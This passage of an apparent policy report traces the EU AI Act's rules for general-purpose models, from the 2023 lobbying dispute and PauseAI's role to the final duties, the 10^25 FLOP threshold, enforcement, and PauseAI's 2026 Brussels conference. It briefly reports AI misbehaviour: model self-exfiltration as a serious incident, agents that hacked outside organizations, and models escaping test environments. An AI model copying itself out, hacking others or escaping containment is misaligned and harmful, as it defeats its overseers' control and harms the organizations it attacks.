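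Academics made the same case to wider audiences. *A Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, from CAIML, a research center at TU Wien in Vienna, compared the Act to the enforceable rules that had made food, medicine and aviation safer. Mozilla Foundation's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* cited an earlier 2023 brief on how the Act should regulate the models, co-signed by more than 60 AI experts and 12 institutions. About a week before the trilogue, Jascha Bareis of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology asked fellow internet researchers to sign a petition at foundation-models.eu. *Help against watering down the AI act!* (Bareis, 2023) argued that regulation had to come before the models entered society, but did not name the petition's organizers.

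The European Digital SME Alliance was probably the most useful ally. Its members would have to build products on the models, so ministers could not easily dismiss it as hostile to business. Both the Future of Life Institute and AI4People cited its 45,000 members, though that number doesn't show how many of them had an opinion on foundation models.

### What PauseAI did

PauseAI's published records show no protest, letter or lobbying on the AI Act in November or December 2023. The last 2023 protest on PauseAI's list was at Bletchley Park on November 1, and the only one in Brussels was the May protest at Microsoft. PauseAI updated the list after a protest in San Francisco on February 12, 2024, but added no later protests from 2023. Its lists of milestones and achievements do not mention the Act either. A March 2026 index of PauseAI's web pages still includes announcements of small protests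 from 2023, even a canceled one in New York, but no page on the November dispute.

PauseAI is also absent from the Avaaz letter, and the Future of Life Institute did not mention PauseAI in its newsletter. Nothing connects the group to the foundation-models.eu petition, but the petition's organizers are unknown, so this is weak evidence that it was not involved. Members may have signed petitions or letters in their own names.

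A list of protests would not include emails to ministers, phone calls or private meetings, and PauseAI did try to arrange such meetings. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that Meindertsma had scheduled one with a European Commission cabinet official for the day of the May protest, but that it was postponed. On a later page, PauseAI claimed "many meetings with politicians and other stakeholders" but gave no names or dates, so some could have taken place in late 2023. The registers in which senior Commission officials and MEPs record their meetings would be a better source than the protest list, although they would not cover calls and emails.

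Still, PauseAI is unlikely to have run a large hidden campaign. It depended on volunteers, and groups that lobby on a bill usually want their supporters to know. In a later funding plan, PauseAI proposed hiring a policy director, who would help teach volunteers to lobby, only if it raised €600,000. It had also already judged that none of the planned laws would prevent or delay superintelligence, which may be why it stayed out of the dispute. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI shared much of its concern about superintelligence but still thought the rules were worth defending.

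PauseAI's volunteers turned to the European Parliament during the next election campaign. In *PauseAI EU2024 Initiative*, a post on the group's Discord server, wet-aqua proposed sending a letter through all 27 member states to collect signatures from unions and professors. The letter would reach the Parliament on June 5, 2024, the day before the elections began, and an online petition would accompany it. The post does not mention the AI Act or show that anyone carried out the plan.

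PauseAI's work at the Parliament is better documented for 2026, when it announced a February 23 demonstration outside the building to demand a global treaty. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling MEPs that the AI Act was important but "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence. PauseAI had made the same objection less politely in October 2023.

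### Allies and partners

The Existential Risk Observatory had the clearest link to PauseAI in 2023. Its director, Otto Barten, wrote the July article in Time with Meindertsma, and Volpicelli identified one of the five Brussels protesters as Ruben Dieleman, who worked at the observatory. Barten later joined PauseAI's board. But the observatory did not sign the Avaaz letter, and its work with PauseAI concerned the pause, not the AI Act.

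There is no comparable evidence that PauseAI worked with the Future of Life Institute or ControlAI that year. PauseAI had cited the institute's open letter, and Campaign for AI Safety mentioned PauseAI's protests and ControlAI's British campaign in the same update, but neither required the groups to work together.

PauseAI's funding is not evidence of a partnership either. In May 2023 PauseAI told Volpicelli that no interest groups or sponsors backed it. The foundation that now receives its donations dates from February 13, 2024, two months after the trilogue, so grants to it, from the Future of Life Institute or anyone else, would not show that PauseAI and the donor had campaigned together in 2023.

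### Did the campaign defeat the exemption?

ControlAI says its campaign drew media and public attention to the exemption. That claim is fair, since Euronews reported its poll a week before the trilogue. ControlAI also says the campaign "defeated" the exemption, which is much harder to support.

The Parliament had demanded binding duties since June, months before ControlAI's campaign, and the Act could not pass without the Parliament's approval. Its negotiators had walked out over the issue on November 10 and had not dropped the demand by November 27. Spain sent the governments its draft with binding duties one day before YouGov published ControlAI's poll, so the poll cannot explain the draft. Earlier letters and press coverage may have influenced it.

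The three governments also wanted an AI Act, and holding out for a complete exemption could have left them without one. The approaching elections put pressure on both sides, so the deadline alone does not explain why the governments gave up more. But the Parliament could cite an earlier near-agreement on tiers and a presidency that had again proposed binding rules.

Campaigners probably made it easier for the Parliament to hold its position by giving its negotiators evidence that researchers, small businesses and much of the public were on their side, and by making the exemption more embarrassing for the governments that wanted it. But no government or negotiator is on record as changing position because of ControlAI. Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023) makes the more modest claim that the deal followed "pushback" from experts, academics, civil society organizations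 and "many others". The institute did not include its own campaign among the ten things it was proudest of that year.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which had campaigned on the same side, did not see the outcome as a victory. It said Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales" and blamed them for diluting the requirements through the French and German governments (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). The two accounts are compatible, because a failed attempt to remove the rules could still have weakened them.

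## The rules agreed in December 2023, set against PauseAI's demands

The trilogue that opened on December 6, 2023 ended late on December 8 with a deal on the whole AI Act, after some 36 hours of negotiation. The text kept binding duties for developers, divided into two tiers, and developers could use the codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted as one way to meet those duties. The Act calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. The Parliament approved it in March 2024, and it entered into force on August 1 of that year.

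### Duties for every provider

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
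- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect works whose owners have reserved their rights;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The information that providers must give other companies partly addresses the European Digital SME Alliance's complaint, since small firms now have a legal basis for requesting it. But providers only have to describe a model's faults, so small firms still have to deal with them.

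Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary because, according to the European Commission's FAQ, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data went into a model. The Parliament's June text had no such exemption. Mistral, which had released its first model openly, was an obvious beneficiary.

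Nothing on this list requires a provider to make its model safer. The June text would have required every provider to reduce foreseeable risks, but the final law places that kind of duty only on providers of models with systemic risk.

### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A common estimate of that total is:

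FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. More data increases the total in the same way as more parameters, so the smaller model would also exceed the threshold if its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens.

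OpenAI has not said how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of training runs, estimates about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the final law's threshold. Spain's draft of November 28 had set the threshold at 10^26, which GPT-4 would not have reached on this estimate, although the draft's alternative test of 10,000 business users might have covered it. On computation, the final law was stricter than this draft, which was the starting point for the last round of talks.

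A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards generally don't count, because the test is how much risk the model would pose without them. The Commission can also designate an equally capable model that was trained with less compute, and it must update the threshold when technical progress requires it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

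A provider whose model crosses the threshold has four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Article 55*. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The European Commission counts theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, along with "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

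The article does not specify who should do the adversarial testing. Spain's earlier scheme would have used vetted outside testers, while the final text lets a company test its own model.

### Codes of practice and fines

Like Spain's November draft, the Act lets companies use codes of practice as one way to show compliance until official technical standards exist. A company that leaves a code, as X left the one on disinformation, must still meet its legal obligations but loses a convenient means of proving it.

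Under *Article 101* of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If turnover is below €500 million, the fixed sum is higher, so a small developer could in theory lose a larger share of its turnover than Google, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

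### The four positions compared

The column for PauseAI follows the 2024 version of its program.

| | PauseAI | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before training | Yes, above a set size; no training beyond GPT-4 unless safety "can be guaranteed" | No | No | No; the provider notifies the Commission of the largest models |
| Proof of safety before release | Yes; independent tests and official approval | No approval, but the provider had to test the model and reduce risks | No; the provider describes the model in a model card | No approval; providers of models with systemic risk evaluate them and mitigate risks |
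| Binding duties | Yes, including a ban on the most powerful systems | Yes, the same for all foundation models | Only the model card | Yes, in two tiers |
| Sanctions | Developers liable for crimes committed with their systems | Fines | None at first; later only for repeated breaches of transparency rules | Fines; the Commission can also have a model restricted or recalled |
| International agency | Yes, like the one for nuclear energy | No | No | No; the AI Office acts for the EU |

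PauseAI wanted governments to decide whether a model should be built, and none of the other three texts gives anyone that power. Under the Act, a company planning a training run at a hundred times the threshold has to notify the Commission, assess the risks and secure the model, but it does not need a licence or have to wait for a reply.

PauseAI's demands and the Act set nearly the same thresholds but attach different consequences to them. PauseAI would ban models more powerful than GPT-4, starting at 10^25 FLOP, a number it may have taken from the Act. (Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 itself is above that line.) At that threshold, the Act requires a notification and imposes a set of duties. PauseAI also wants prior approval for training runs above one billion parameters, whereas the EU requires some paperwork from developers at roughly that size. This is about where the Commission begins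 to treat a model as general-purpose. Its guidelines, adopted on July 18, 2025 according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), use 10^23 FLOP as an indication, which the Commission equates with a billion parameters and a large dataset.

The Act's closest equivalent to the "pre-training checks" that a PauseAI volunteer suggested in 2023 is the timing of the notification. The Commission expects providers to estimate the computation before a large run begins, so it can learn of a model before it is finished. It can then ask questions and encourage cooperation, but it has no explicit legal power to stop the run.

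The two approaches also differ on how much risk is tolerable. The Commission writes of models that present "acceptable" systemic risk after mitigation, as regulators do for aircraft or medicines. PauseAI doubts that the comparison holds for a superintelligent system, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. If PauseAI is right, a duty to mitigate is too weak however large the fine, but if the comparison does hold, requiring a guarantee of safety would set a standard that no useful technology meets.

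### Verdicts on the compromise

Agence Europe judged the deal largely a win for the Parliament. But Corporate Europe Observatory called it a major victory for the big technology companies, arguing that most of the duties the Parliament had proposed were gone and that only transparency rules remained for models below the threshold.

That describes the lower tier fairly. The organization was less convincing when it played down the upper tier by saying that only GPT-4 met the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates also put Google's Gemini Ultra above it, and training runs were growing quickly, so a count from March 2024 was bound to go out of date.

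It also quoted Mistral's Mensch, who called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, who credited "significant improvements on the finish line". These remarks are good evidence that the rules burdened the two firms less than they had feared, but weaker evidence that the rules are too lenient for everyone, since by Corporate Europe Observatory's own account neither firm had a model in the upper tier. Mensch still had a reservation, saying that the Act should not force Mistral to disclose business secrets.

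Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline, since the Act is weaker than the June text but stronger than the non-paper. Who weakened it is less clear. The Parliament had already accepted tiers by October 24, more than two weeks before France and Germany led the revolt in the Council. That revolt therefore cannot explain why most developers escaped the stricter duties, but lobbying earlier in the year might.

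### From the law to its enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large training run as one model, so a product released in 2026 under a new name can still qualify for the 2027 deadline.

The code of practice came out in July 2025. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone. It held technical talks with the companies and promised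 to treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith.

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. *Article 93* also allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses faces a fine. The AI Office can first open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

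These providers must address risks that include loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). PauseAI's complaint that no planned measure would even delay superintelligence is therefore slightly overstated, because a recall could delay the use of a dangerous model in Europe. However, a recall would not undo the model's training or bind anyone elsewhere.

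The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept these rules and mainly concerns other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission, it delays the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also adds bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The package expanded the AI Office's enforcement role as well, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text, which incorporates the amendments, still contains the documentation duties, the 10^25 threshold, the power of recall and the 3% fine.

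Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

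By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

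The text supports both sides of the dispute over whether the Act covers models before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet providers must assess risks that stem from development, and the Commission holds that a model used only inside a company can count as being on the market if it is essential to a product sold in the EU or affects people's rights there. A model still in testing may meet neither condition. If the exclusion is read to cover such models, the law would be weakest before release, the stage that worries PauseAI most.

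Some also doubt that the AI Office has enough people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

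### PauseAI's return to Brussels

PauseAI returned to Brussels in February 2026, when the duties were in force but the Commission could not yet enforce them. It trained volunteers over a weekend, then on Monday, February 23, held a conference inside the European Parliament and a demonstration on the square outside. PauseAI counted around 100 protesters, compared with five in May 2023.

In its announcement, PauseAI called on the EU to open negotiations for a global treaty. The treaty would pause the development of systems beyond the current state of the art until safety research had made demonstrable progress, and would provide for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring of computing power. PauseAI's tone towards the AI Act had changed since 2023, and it now credited the EU with having "shown leadership" through the Act and asked it to go further.

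The conference drew speakers PauseAI could not have counted on three years earlier. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the MEPs that the world was heading towards a loss of control. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who had defended the foundation-model rules in 2023, spoke about jobs. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that loss of control was a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk." Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian MEP, went furthest and saw political momentum building towards a moratorium. These are individual members' views as reported by PauseAI, and the Parliament has not adopted them.

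Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, also gave reasons why the EU should matter when few of the leading labs are there, a question the group had left open in 2023. The most advanced chips depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, with optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany, so Europe controls something every large developer needs. He added that countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that the EU's data-protection law had changed practices worldwide without American participation.

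The point about chips is the strongest of these. Emissions fall somewhat even if a large country stays out of a climate treaty, but a pause without the United States would leave many of the leading developers free to continue. The data-protection law works because companies want access to European customers, and the AI Act's power of recall depends on this too, so neither affects a model that a company trains and uses in California. Withholding ASML's machines could slow training there. It would also cause a trade conflict with the United States, and none of the MEPs whom PauseAI quoted proposed one.
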